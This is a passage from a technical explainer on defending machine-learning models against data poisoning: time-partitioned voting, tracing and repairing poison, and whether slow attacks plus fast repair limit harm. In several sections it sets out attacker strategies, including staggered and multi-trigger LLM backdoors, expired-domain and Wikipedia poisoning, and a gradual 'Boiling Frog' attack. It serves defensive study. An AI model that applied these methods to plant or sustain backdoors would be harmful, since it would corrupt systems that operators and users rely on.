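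A vote of 13 to 11 for the suspect answer usually proves little, because changing one vote produces a tie and changing two reverses the result. If the two newest models voted with the majority, an attack that began only a month or two ago could have decided the vote. The vote is informative only if the newest models voted against the suspect answer. If the 11 newest models cast all the votes against it, any attack that decided the vote must have begun at least a year ago.

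The order of the votes can also suggest where to start tracing. If every model up to March predicts "stop" and every model since April predicts "speed limit", the operator should search the April data first. This is only a clue, because an ordinary change in the data can produce the same pattern.

### Results on news headlines

Wang and Feizi tested temporal aggregation on headlines from the news site HuffPost, which the models had to sort into 41 categories. The dataset contained 191,939 headlines published over 71 months, from February 2012 to December 2017, or about 2,700 per month. Publication dates suit the assumption well, since someone who submits a poisoned headline can't choose the day the site publishes it.

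The test imitated monthly updates. For each of the last 35 months, models trained only on earlier months classified that month's headlines. They classified 91,329 headlines in total. A headline counted as robust for a given earliness or duration if the vote was right and the guarantee held. The researchers tried 20 combinations of the amount of data per model (1 to 12 months) and the number of models voting (6 to 24).

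The baseline was a single model trained on the latest month, which reached 54.09 per cent accuracy. With 24 models trained on one month each, the vote was guaranteed for what Wang and Feizi call a "sizable share" of headlines, relative to that baseline. The guarantee covered attacks that began up to roughly 8 to 11 months earlier, and attacks that lasted up to roughly 6 to 9 months. No guarantee with 24 models can exceed 12 months, so the earliness figures are close to the maximum. Using more models made the guarantees much longer and reduced accuracy only slightly. Using more months per model considerably shortened the duration guarantee, as expected from the count above.

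These results are strong for the headlines they cover, because they hold against any attack within the time limit. But nearly half of the headlines were misclassified without any attack, and the guarantee doesn't help with those. Wang and Feizi also calculated the guarantees from data they assumed to be clean, and did not run any attacks.

A bigger gap is that all the models used the same pretrained language model, RoBERTa, to turn each headline into 768 numbers. Only the final layer of each model learned from the monthly headlines, and the guarantee covers only those headlines. If someone had poisoned RoBERTa's own training data, all 24 votes could have changed at once.

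### The cost of letting old models vote

Old data helps with some topics and hurts with others. The next table compares the accuracy of a single model, without voting, when trained on the latest month of data and on the latest 12 months.

| Category | 1 month (%) | 12 months (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All headlines | 54.09 | 53.15 |
| World news | 59.00 | 25.56 |
| Politics | 62.13 | 53.96 |
| Travel | 52.30 | 62.26 |
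| College | 42.30 | 57.28 |

The collapse in world news probably has to do with changes in how HuffPost sorted its articles, because most categories appeared in only some months. Travel changes slowly, so a model benefits from more examples.

A vote among 24 monthly models gives data from two years ago the same weight as data from last month. A category that HuffPost introduced six months ago can get at most six of the 24 votes. After a company appoints a new director, the older models still output the previous director's name, and the new name may take about a year to win the vote. The vote cannot distinguish a true change from a poisoned one, so it delays both.

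*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) described the same trade-off earlier in computer security, for detectors that learn what normal activity looks like and raise an alarm when something lies too far from the average. If such a detector never discards old data, the number of samples an attacker needs grows exponentially with how far they want to shift the average. But the detector also becomes less and less able to adapt to normal changes.

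The extra computation is modest by comparison. Operators who already retrain regularly still train only one new model per update. Answering a query takes $k$ models instead of one, but if they share everything except the last layer, as in the headline test, most of the computation happens only once. Avoiding the risk of a poisoned shared model requires separate models, which take more computation.

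### A slow attack on a detector that filters its own data

The guarantee for duration also requires that the effect of poison end once the data containing it is no longer used for training. *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studies an attack that shows how this can fail. The target was a detector that monitors an internet provider's network for sudden floods of traffic, which attackers use to knock a victim offline. Every week, the detector relearned what normal traffic looked like from the previous week's traffic, after the old version had removed everything it classified as abnormal.

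The attacker sends junk traffic along the route of the planned flood, so that large swings there begin to look normal. When the attacker did this for one week and raised average traffic by 10 per cent, the share of floods the detector missed rose from 3.67 to 28 per cent. In a slower version, called Boiling Frog, the attacker starts with a little junk and adds more each week. Each week's detector accepts slightly more junk as normal, and that junk enters the next week's training data.

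The detector missed 50 per cent of the floods after three weeks of growth at 5 per cent a week, and more than 70 per cent when the growth was 15 per cent a week. The faster attack was easier to notice at first, while at the slower rates the detector rejected only about 5 per cent of the junk. The slow attacks ran on simulated traffic, because the real traffic varied too much from week to week for the detector to work consistently. The researchers' own defence uses medians, which a few extreme values hardly affect, and they report that poisoning has little effect on it.

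An operator who uses temporal aggregation could create the same weakness by letting October's model clean or label November's data. Poison from October could then affect the November model even if the attacker had stopped posting. The guarantee for earliness would still hold, because every affected model would come after the start of the attack, but the guarantee for duration would fail, because the effect could outlast the last poisoned sample. Models that learn from text written by earlier models have the same problem.

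*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) develops guarantees for learners that update continually while an attacker watches training and adjusts the poison in response. Such adjustments do not weaken either of temporal aggregation's guarantees within the time limit, because both already assume that the attacker fully controls every affected vote.

### Why the method does not carry over to text

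Classifiers each choose one label from a list, so their votes are easy to count. If 24 language models each write a paragraph, probably no two will be the same. The models could vote on one token at a time, but each token depends on the ones before it. As Ghitu and Wicker explain, a guarantee for the tenth token assumes that the first nine stay the same. If an attacker changes the first token, the guarantees for all later ones no longer apply.

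Faro and colleagues divided 100 billion tokens of web text from 2013 to 2024 into six two-year slices and trained a separate 480-million-parameter language model on each. They wanted to keep answers from using facts from after the question's date, and did not consider poisoning. Over eight standard tests, the best combinations of the six models averaged 49.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 52.5 per cent for one model trained on all the data. The loss is fairly small, though larger models may behave differently.

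But this system averages the models' probabilities instead of counting votes, which gives one poisoned model too much power. Suppose all six models have equal weight, and the five honest ones agree on the most likely next word, each giving it a probability of 0.15. If the poisoned model gives a different word a probability of 1, the honest models' word averages 0.125 and the poisoned model's word averages at least 0.167, so the poisoned model's word ranks higher.

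Ghitu and Wicker return to voting with a different guarantee. Most changes to a text are harmless, so the operator can calculate how much an attacker must poison to produce a particular harmful word. Suppose 24 models are completing advice on what to mix with bleach, and 14 vote for "water", eight for "vinegar" and two for "soap". Changing three votes from "water" to "vinegar" could make the two words tie. Mixing bleach with ammonia produces a toxic gas, and to make "ammonia" win, the attacker has to change eight votes, seven from "water" and one from "vinegar".

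Targeted Partition Aggregation calculates this number for any word. It can also treat a whole phrase as one choice, or check a harmful sentence word by word. In one test, it guaranteed that an AI agent's calls to other software would stay free of specified harmful changes even if an attacker altered up to 0.5 per cent of the training data. Voting reduced the success rate of practical backdoor attacks from 40–48 per cent to below 6 per cent.

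These guarantees limit the number of samples, because Ghitu and Wicker did not divide the data by date. If each of the 24 models had learned from a different month, the same count would mean that an attacker had to poison at least eight months of data to produce "ammonia". The operator would still have to run 24 models for every word. Ghitu and Wicker found that training only part of each model makes this much faster but weakens the guarantee, and they consider slow answers an unsolved problem.

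## Whether slow attacks and fast repair make poisoning hard to exploit

A voting defence can force an attacker to keep poisoning for months, while tracing and retraining can end some attacks within days. In a short discussion in their paper on temporal aggregation, Wang and Feizi suggest combining the two, and conjecture that poisoning may become hard to exploit if attacks take a long time to build up and defenders reverse them soon after they succeed. The operator would not have to prevent every attack, because the attacker would have to work for months on each one and could use it for only a few days.

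Wang and Feizi ran no experiment on the conjecture, and nobody seems to have tested it as a whole since. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* calls their setting the closest to its own, but it studies attackers who adapt to the model during training, not operators who trace and repair. The evidence comes from separate studies of the conjecture's five premises:

1. An attack needs a long build-up before it works.
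2. Someone soon notices that the attacker is using it.
3. The operator finds enough of the poison.
4. The operator removes its effect quickly.
5. The attacker then has to start again from the beginning.

### The share of time an attack works

Suppose an attacker poisons the data for $B$ days and then uses the attack for $W$ days, until the operator puts a repaired model into service. If the attacker then starts again, the attack works for this share of the time:

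$$\frac{W}{B+W}.$$

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. An attacker who has to outvote 24 unanimous monthly models may need 13 months, or about 395 days. If the operator ends each attack after 14 days, the attack works for 14 of every 409 days, or 3.4 per cent of the time. Without the vote, the attacker may only have to wait 30 days for the next monthly update, and the attack then works 32 per cent of the time.

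| Build-up time | Window of 14 days | Window of 365 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 32% | 92% |
| 395 days | 3.4% | 48% |

The last column assumes that noticing the attack takes a year and that tracing and repair take no time. The attack still works almost half the time, even though the attacker must prepare for 13 months. The earlier example of an attacker who strikes once a week had an average window of 53 weeks, so a year is not an extreme assumption.

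The share stays below 5 per cent only if the build-up is more than 19 times as long as the window. This gives the operator about 20 days to notice, trace and repair the poisoning if the build-up takes 395 days, but only about a day and a half if it takes 30.

*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* measures an attacker's success in a similar way, as a long-run average:

$$\rho=\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_{\text{adv}}(\theta_t)\Big].$$

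Here $\theta_t$ are the model's parameters after update $t$, and $\ell_{\text{adv}}$ is what the attacker gains from a model with those parameters. If the gain is 1 while the attack works and 0 otherwise, $\rho$ is the share of time the attack works. The general version can also give some days more weight than others, which matters when an attacker needs the attack to work on only one particular day.

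### How long the build-up takes

Ordinary training doesn't force an attacker to go slowly. Souly and colleagues took a half-trained Pythia language model with 6.9 billion parameters and trained it further on text in which 0.1 to 5 per cent of the samples were poisoned. The poison taught the model to switch from English to German after a trigger. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned samples switched about equally often, however much clean text had come in between. An operator therefore can't make an attacker need more poisoned samples just by adding clean data.

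When a large share of the samples in a training step were poisoned, the model had to see more poisoned samples before the attack worked. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of steps on poisoned data before the attack works, so putting many poisoned samples in the same step partly wastes them. An operator might therefore weaken a sudden burst of poison by training on text in the order it was collected, which would concentrate the burst in fewer steps. But the effect appeared only when poison was very dense, and the attacker could make up for it by posting more poisoned text.

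Posting poisoned content can take only minutes, as with edits timed to a Wikipedia snapshot. Attackers who buy expired web addresses also don't have to wait for a list of image links to age. Carlini and colleagues found that on the day the COYO-700M dataset was released, 0.1 per cent of its images were already at expired addresses that an attacker could have bought for less than 1,000 dollars.

The defence therefore has to create the long build-up. The best-supported part of the conjecture is that temporal aggregation can do this for at least some of a classifier's answers, though it does not yet work for free text.

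An operator could hold back all new data for six months before training on it, including for language models, but this would reduce the share of time when an attack is ready only if somebody used those months to find the poison. Otherwise, it would only delay the first attack. The attacker could post poison for a new attack each day, and after the first six months the attacks would become ready one after another.

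### How quickly the operator can end an attack

How long an attacker can exploit a poisoned model depends on how quickly the operator notices the poisoning, traces it and removes it. The evidence is weakest for noticing. A backdoor that the attacker rarely uses can go unnoticed for a year, and users may never report a small bias in recommendations. Testing can reveal the poisoning sooner, but only if the operator knows roughly what to look for.

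Tracing works well for image classifiers, where Poison Forensics usually found at least 97 per cent of the poison within a few hours. Shan and colleagues did not design the tool for speed, because a forensic investigation takes place after the attack. Under the conjecture, every hour of tracing lengthens the window, but a few hours matter little if it took months to notice the attack. Tracing is harder for large language models, since searching a pretraining corpus for the source of an attack can take about as much computation as another training pass.

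Finding most of the poison may not be enough, since retraining failed against one backdoor until the operator had found 80 per cent of the poison. Potion, a repair method by Schoepf and colleagues, works when the operator has found far less, but they tested it only on attacks that use a trigger.

Removal also has a mixed record. Retraining a large model can take weeks, and faster methods sometimes fail even with a perfect list of the poisoned examples. In the MUBox comparison by Li and colleagues, two methods kept a classifier accurate but left it reproducing close to 100 per cent of the attacker's false labels.

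An operator who replays the attack event will notice such a failure and can try again, but each attempt adds to the window. If an attempt takes $D$ days and succeeds with probability $s$, success takes $D/s$ days on average. Suppose noticing takes almost no time, each attempt takes 14 days and half of them succeed. The average window is then 28 days instead of 14, and with a build-up of 395 days the share rises from 3.4 to 6.6 per cent. An unreliable repair is tolerable if the operator checks the result. A repair that only appears to work is much worse, because the operator has to notice the attack again.

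### Whether the attacker has to start again

The formula assumes that a repair removes all the poison. If some stays in the data, the next attack needs less preparation. Suppose an attack needs 250 documents, the attacker has planted 5,000, and the operator finds and removes 4,800. The attack stops working, but 200 documents remain, so the attacker needs to plant only 50 more, a fifth of the number needed when starting from none.

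Some of the remaining poison may lose its effect as the model trains on clean data. *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (2024) tested attackers who tried to make a jointly trained image model worse at recognising one class. When they poisoned only the first 120 rounds, later clean training undid the damage. When they attacked in later rounds, the damage lasted for another 30 to 50 rounds. Attacks that started too late also failed, because the poison needed several rounds to take effect.

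In the language-switching experiment, Souly and colleagues continued with at least 1,700 steps of clean training after the attack's success rate had reached nearly 100 per cent. The rate then fell slowly, and the speed of the decline depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps, so an operator can't predict from the first few updates when a backdoor will be gone.

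Slowing down all learning doesn't solve the problem. A simple model from *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* shows why. The model estimates an average and updates it after each new data point $z_t$ by

$$\theta_{t+1}=(1-\eta)\,\theta_t+\eta z_t,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Suppose the true average is 0 and an attacker supplies one point in 100, each with a value of 100. The estimate drifts towards 1. With $\eta=0.01$, it gets halfway there after about 69 updates on average, and once the attacker stops, it also takes about 69 updates to lose half of the error. With $\eta=0.001$, both take about 693. If the attack works whenever the estimate is above 0.5, slower learning lengthens the build-up and the window together, and the share of time barely improves. The conjecture needs a model that learns from new data slowly but that the operator can correct quickly.

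Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, examine how far an operator can get without tracing anything. In continual learning, a model learns from one dataset, or task, after another. The methods they study keep each new model close to the previous one:

$$w_t\in\arg\min_{w}\Big\{L_t(w)+\tfrac12\lVert w-w_{t-1}\rVert_{H_t}^2\Big\}.$$

Here $L_t$ is the average loss on task $t$, $w_{t-1}$ are the previous parameters, and the matrix $H_t$ sets how strongly the method resists each kind of change. The defender chooses $H_t$, and the attacker tries to make the model worse at all tasks.

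Hu and Duan prove that in some problems no choice of $H_t$ can guarantee that the model's excess error shrinks to zero if the attacker poisons a constant share of the tasks and shifts their data in a consistent direction. The same is true if the attacker adds random noise whose permitted size keeps growing with the number of tasks. A consistent shift is hard to defend against because it can look exactly like a real change in the data, so a defence that blocks it would also block what the model needs to learn.

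A guarantee is possible if the attacker poisons only a fixed number of tasks, however long training lasts. The operator can't reject every large update, because a clean task that is correcting earlier damage may also produce one. Hu and Duan therefore compare the last two updates in a way that cancels the influence of everything before them. If the result looks suspicious, the method rejects the task by freezing the model.

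An attacker who starts again after every repair doesn't stop after a fixed number of tasks. In the 13-month example, that attacker poisons data nearly all the time, though the attack works only 3.4 per cent of the time. Hu and Duan's negative result therefore suggests that an operator can't rely on resistance to change alone. The result doesn't refute the conjecture, which is only that attacks will rarely work when the operator can also investigate and remove data. Their theorem is also about general damage to the model, not backdoors.

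The strongest reason to expect that an attacker will have to start over after a repair is that the operator may find the person or the weak point behind the attack. Shan and colleagues argue that one successful trace is enough to hold an attacker accountable, so every new attempt carries a risk. That risk may deter a data vendor with a contract and a reputation to lose, but probably not someone who posts on the open web under a new name each time.

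### Ten backdoors used in turn

An attacker doesn't have to prepare attacks one at a time. Suppose they build ten backdoors together over 395 days, each with its own trigger, and use only the first. The operator notices, traces that backdoor's samples and removes them within 14 days. The attacker then switches to the second trigger, and so on. Ten windows follow a single build-up, so the share of time is

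$$\frac{10\times14}{395+10\times14}=\frac{140}{535}\approx 26\%.$$

Event-by-event tracing looks only for the samples behind the observed attack. When Shan and colleagues put up to four backdoors into the same model, their tool still found the right samples with more than 98.8 per cent precision and 96.6 per cent recall. That is an excellent result for identifying the responsible supplier, but the more precisely the tool picks out one attack's samples, the more likely it is to leave the other backdoors in place.

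One language model can also easily hold several backdoors. Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, fine-tuned three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters each to classify texts. They planted three triggers, "James Bond", "Martin King" and "Paris France", using 150 poisoned examples for each trigger. The table shows how often each trigger worked in the Llama model.

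| Trigger | Trained alone | Trained together |
|---|---|---|
| James Bond | 89.5% | 88.2% |
| Martin King | 90.1% | 90.2% |
| Paris France | 91.7% | 91.5% |
| Tom Jerry (never planted) | 19.9% | 21.0% |

In all three models, no planted trigger gained or lost more than 1.5 percentage points when the others were planted in the same model. The experiment used no more than three triggers, so it is not certain that ten would work as well. But the extra effort would be small. If each trigger needed 250 documents, ten would need 2,500, or 0.0016 per cent of the training text of the 13-billion-parameter model that Souly and colleagues poisoned.

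Attackers can do even better by staggering their preparations, because temporal aggregation delays each attack without limiting how many can be prepared in parallel. If they start a new backdoor every 14 days, each one still takes 395 days to build. But after the first 395 days, a new one becomes ready just as the operator removes the previous one, so the attacker always has a working backdoor. This requires only about 29 backdoors in preparation at once.

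The best response is to remove more data than tracing identifies. If the same account supplied the poison for all ten backdoors, deleting everything from that account removes them all at once, and the share falls back to 3.4 per cent. If the operator recognises the common source only after the third attack, the share is 42 days out of 437, or 9.6 per cent.

An attacker can use a separate account for each of the ten backdoors, but they still come from the same period. The operator can set aside every model that learned from that period, whoever supplied the data. After a 13-month attack, this discards more than a year of honest data too. It also fails against staggered attacks, which leave no clean period after the attacker's first post.

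Some repairs may remove backdoors that nobody has found. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* tested its method on models with three unknown backdoors at once, all meant to make the model answer harmful requests. The triggers were a random string, Shakespearean style and a particular sentence structure. In the Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, planting a dummy backdoor and then removing it by training the model to refuse cut the triggers' success rates from 57–96 per cent to 4 per cent or less.

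General training in refusal doesn't explain this result. When the same researchers fine-tuned a poisoned Llama model on refusals without a planted trigger, the unknown backdoors still worked between 24 and 88 per cent of the time. But a dummy backdoor that made the model insult the user did not reliably remove one that made it answer harmful requests, so an attacker with ten backdoors could give each a different purpose. The developer could respond by planting several dummies, but this would take more computation and might make the model less useful.

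Using several similar triggers may also make an attack easier to discover. When Sivapiromrat and colleagues trained a model on several triggers close to "James Bond" in the model's internal representation, the word "James" alone set off the behaviour 71 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent when "James Bond" was the only trigger. This makes the attack more flexible, but ordinary users are also more likely to set it off by accident and report it.

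### A repair that leaves a narrow majority

Suppose 24 monthly models vote on whether a sign says "stop", and an attacker has poisoned the newest 13. They vote 13 to 11 for "speed limit". The operator traces the attack but finds enough evidence to remove only three of the poisoned models. The remaining 21 vote 11 to 10 for "stop". If the operator replays the attack event, the answer is now right, so the repair appears to have worked.

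The repair has restored almost none of the protection. If the attacker poisons one more month, a new poisoned model joins the vote, the oldest clean one drops out, and "speed limit" wins again by 11 to 10. The second attack therefore takes one month, compared with 13 for the first. If each attack works for 14 days before it is repaired, an attacker who could repeat this one-month attack would have a working attack 32 per cent of the time, rather than the 3.4 per cent possible if every attack took 13 months.

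The time needed for the next attack depends on how far ahead the right answer is. If $g$ models vote for the right answer and $w$ for the attacker's, each further poisoned month lowers $g$ by one and raises $w$ by one, as long as the models that drop out are clean. The attacker needs $m$ months, where

$$m>\frac{g-w}{2}.$$

If a tie is enough, $m$ can also equal the right-hand side.

| Repair | Votes afterwards | Months until the next attack works |
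|---|---|---|
| Remove 3 poisoned models | 11 to 10 | 1 |
| Retrain 3 without the poison | 14 to 10 | 2–3 |
| Remove all 13 | 11 to 0 | 6 |
| Retrain all 13 without the poison | 24 to 0 | 12–13 |

An operator should therefore measure a repair by the lead it restores, not only by whether the answer is right. Removing all 13 models restores a safe lead fastest, but the 11 that remain lack any information about the past 13 months. Removal can serve as a stopgap while the operator retrains the removed models.

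A single model has no votes for the operator to count, but its backdoor can also stop working while enough poison remains for a few more poisoned samples to bring it back. To check for this, the operator could train a test copy on a small, known amount of fresh poison and see whether the backdoor appears sooner than it does in a model that never had it.

### Cheaper repair with one model per period

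Training separate models on separate periods also reduces the work of removing poison. If each model is trained on $n$ months of data, an attack that lasted $d$ months can affect at most $d+n-1$ models, the same number that limits the guarantee for duration, and the operator can leave the rest unchanged. SISA no longer saves work when the poison is scattered across its parts, but dividing the data by date confines a short attack to a few models, however many samples it contains.

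The table shows what it takes to repair a four-month attack when 24 models vote. The last column gives the total months of data the retrained models must process, counting each month once for every model that uses it.

| Months of data per model | Models to retrain | Share of the 24 models | Months of data to train on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 17% | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 25% | 18 |
| 6 | 9 | 38% | 54 |
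| 12 | 15 | 63% | 180 |

Repair with monthly models requires training on one sixth as much data as retraining one large model on all 24 months. If each model covers six months instead, the training periods overlap, and repair takes more than twice as much compute as retraining the single model, assuming all the models are the same size. Short periods are therefore better both for repair and for the guarantee against short attacks, provided that each month has enough data to train a useful model.

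A defence that slows attacks also increases the work of repairing them, because a successful attack that takes longer will have affected more models. After a 13-month attack on a set of 24 monthly models, the operator has to retrain 13 of them, or 54 per cent. But the models don't depend on one another, so the operator can retrain them at the same time on separate machines, which takes no longer than training a single model.

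Smaller models would reduce the computation further. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) questions whether each voting model should be as large as one trained on all the data, since it learns from much less. If an operator follows the rule that Souly and colleagues used, 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained on a 24th of the data has a 24th of the parameters. Training it takes $1/24^2$, or 1/576, of the arithmetic needed for the full-size model, and retraining four of them takes 1/144. Answering a question with all 24 small models takes about as much computation as using the large one.

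However, each small model is less capable, and voting can't fully make up for that. The approach also no longer saves retraining if the models share a large pretrained component and that component is poisoned, because the operator then has to replace it and retrain everything built on it.

The operator needs reliable dates for the poisoned samples to know which models an attack has affected. If the trace is incomplete, its first and last dates give only a minimum for $d$. When each model uses one month of data, retraining the models for an extra month or two on either side of those dates takes little compute. This protects against poison the trace missed as long as the operator also excludes the source of the known poison, since the new models could otherwise learn from the missed samples.

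### Harm that a repair cannot reach

The share of time an attack works is a poor measure of the risk when it needs to work only once, such as getting one malicious program past a detector. An attacker can also choose when to use the attack, and 14 days out of 409 is enough to cover the last two weeks before an election. The conjecture fits attacks that benefit the attacker a little each day, such as biased recommendations or spam, better than attacks with a single valuable target.

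A repair also reaches only the copies that the operator controls. A company that runs its model on its own servers can replace it for everyone at once. If it has published the model's weights, it can't recall any copies that people have downloaded. It can publish a repaired version and a warning, but the attack keeps working for every user who misses them. For those users, the window never closes, and the share of time in which the attack works approaches 100 per cent, however long the build-up was.

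Poisoned datasets spread in the same way. Carlini and colleagues bought some of the expired web addresses in ten image datasets and recorded who tried to download from them, without serving any pictures. Within six months they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. Each download creates a private copy, and correcting the original list of addresses would not clean that copy.

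A poisoned Wikipedia snapshot can likewise help an attacker years later, when a developer trains on it for the first time, because the attacker no longer has to build up the poison. A guarantee against short attacks would still cover this case if the operator dates the passage correctly, since the poisoning lasted only minutes, but a guarantee that covers only recent attacks would not.

Poison can also spread from one model to another. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) recommends signed models, which let users check that a file comes from its stated developer, though not that its training data were clean. It adds that signing is probably not enough, because some developers collect training data by querying an existing model and so pass its poison on.

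How much a new model inherits probably depends on the attack. If the original recommends a certain brand slightly too often, its ordinary answers contain that bias, and a model trained on them can learn it. A backdoor that needs a rare trigger may not spread this way, because nobody is likely to include the trigger in the queries. It is more likely to survive when a developer fine-tunes the poisoned model itself. According to the same paper, some poisoned models contain errors that further training can't remove.

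The operator of the original model may not know that these later models exist. Even if it does, only their developers can repair them, and each must first find out whether the behaviour carried over. A developer can make this easier by recording which models supplied its training data or starting parameters, just as it records the sources of its documents.

### Comparison with flaws in ordinary software

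Computer security researchers have long measured how much time attackers have to use a software flaw before its maker fixes it. Bilge and Dumitraş (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, searched records from 11 million computers for attacks on flaws that were not yet public. These attacks lasted 312 days on average. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied more than 200 exploits for such flaws. The median time from finding a flaw to developing an exploit for it was 22 days.

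With $B=22$ and $W=312$, the formula gives a share of 93 per cent. This is only a rough guide, because the two figures come from different sets of flaws and $B$ leaves out the time needed to find a flaw. It still shows that months of unnoticed use are normal in a field with far more experience of detecting attacks. A 14-day window for poisoning would be very good by comparison.

Attacks on a flaw often rise sharply once it becomes public, as Bilge and Dumitraş also found, because many more attackers learn about it before every user has installed the fix. A poisoned model with published weights has the same problem. Announcing the trigger helps users test their copies, but it also lets anyone use the backdoor on copies that users haven't replaced.

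A software company can usually correct the faulty lines of code and ship the fix without retraining anything. A model has no such lines to correct, and its next update may bring the poison back from the same source. However, an operator who trains models by period can force a poisoning attack to take months, while a software company has no comparable way to delay attackers who have found a flaw.
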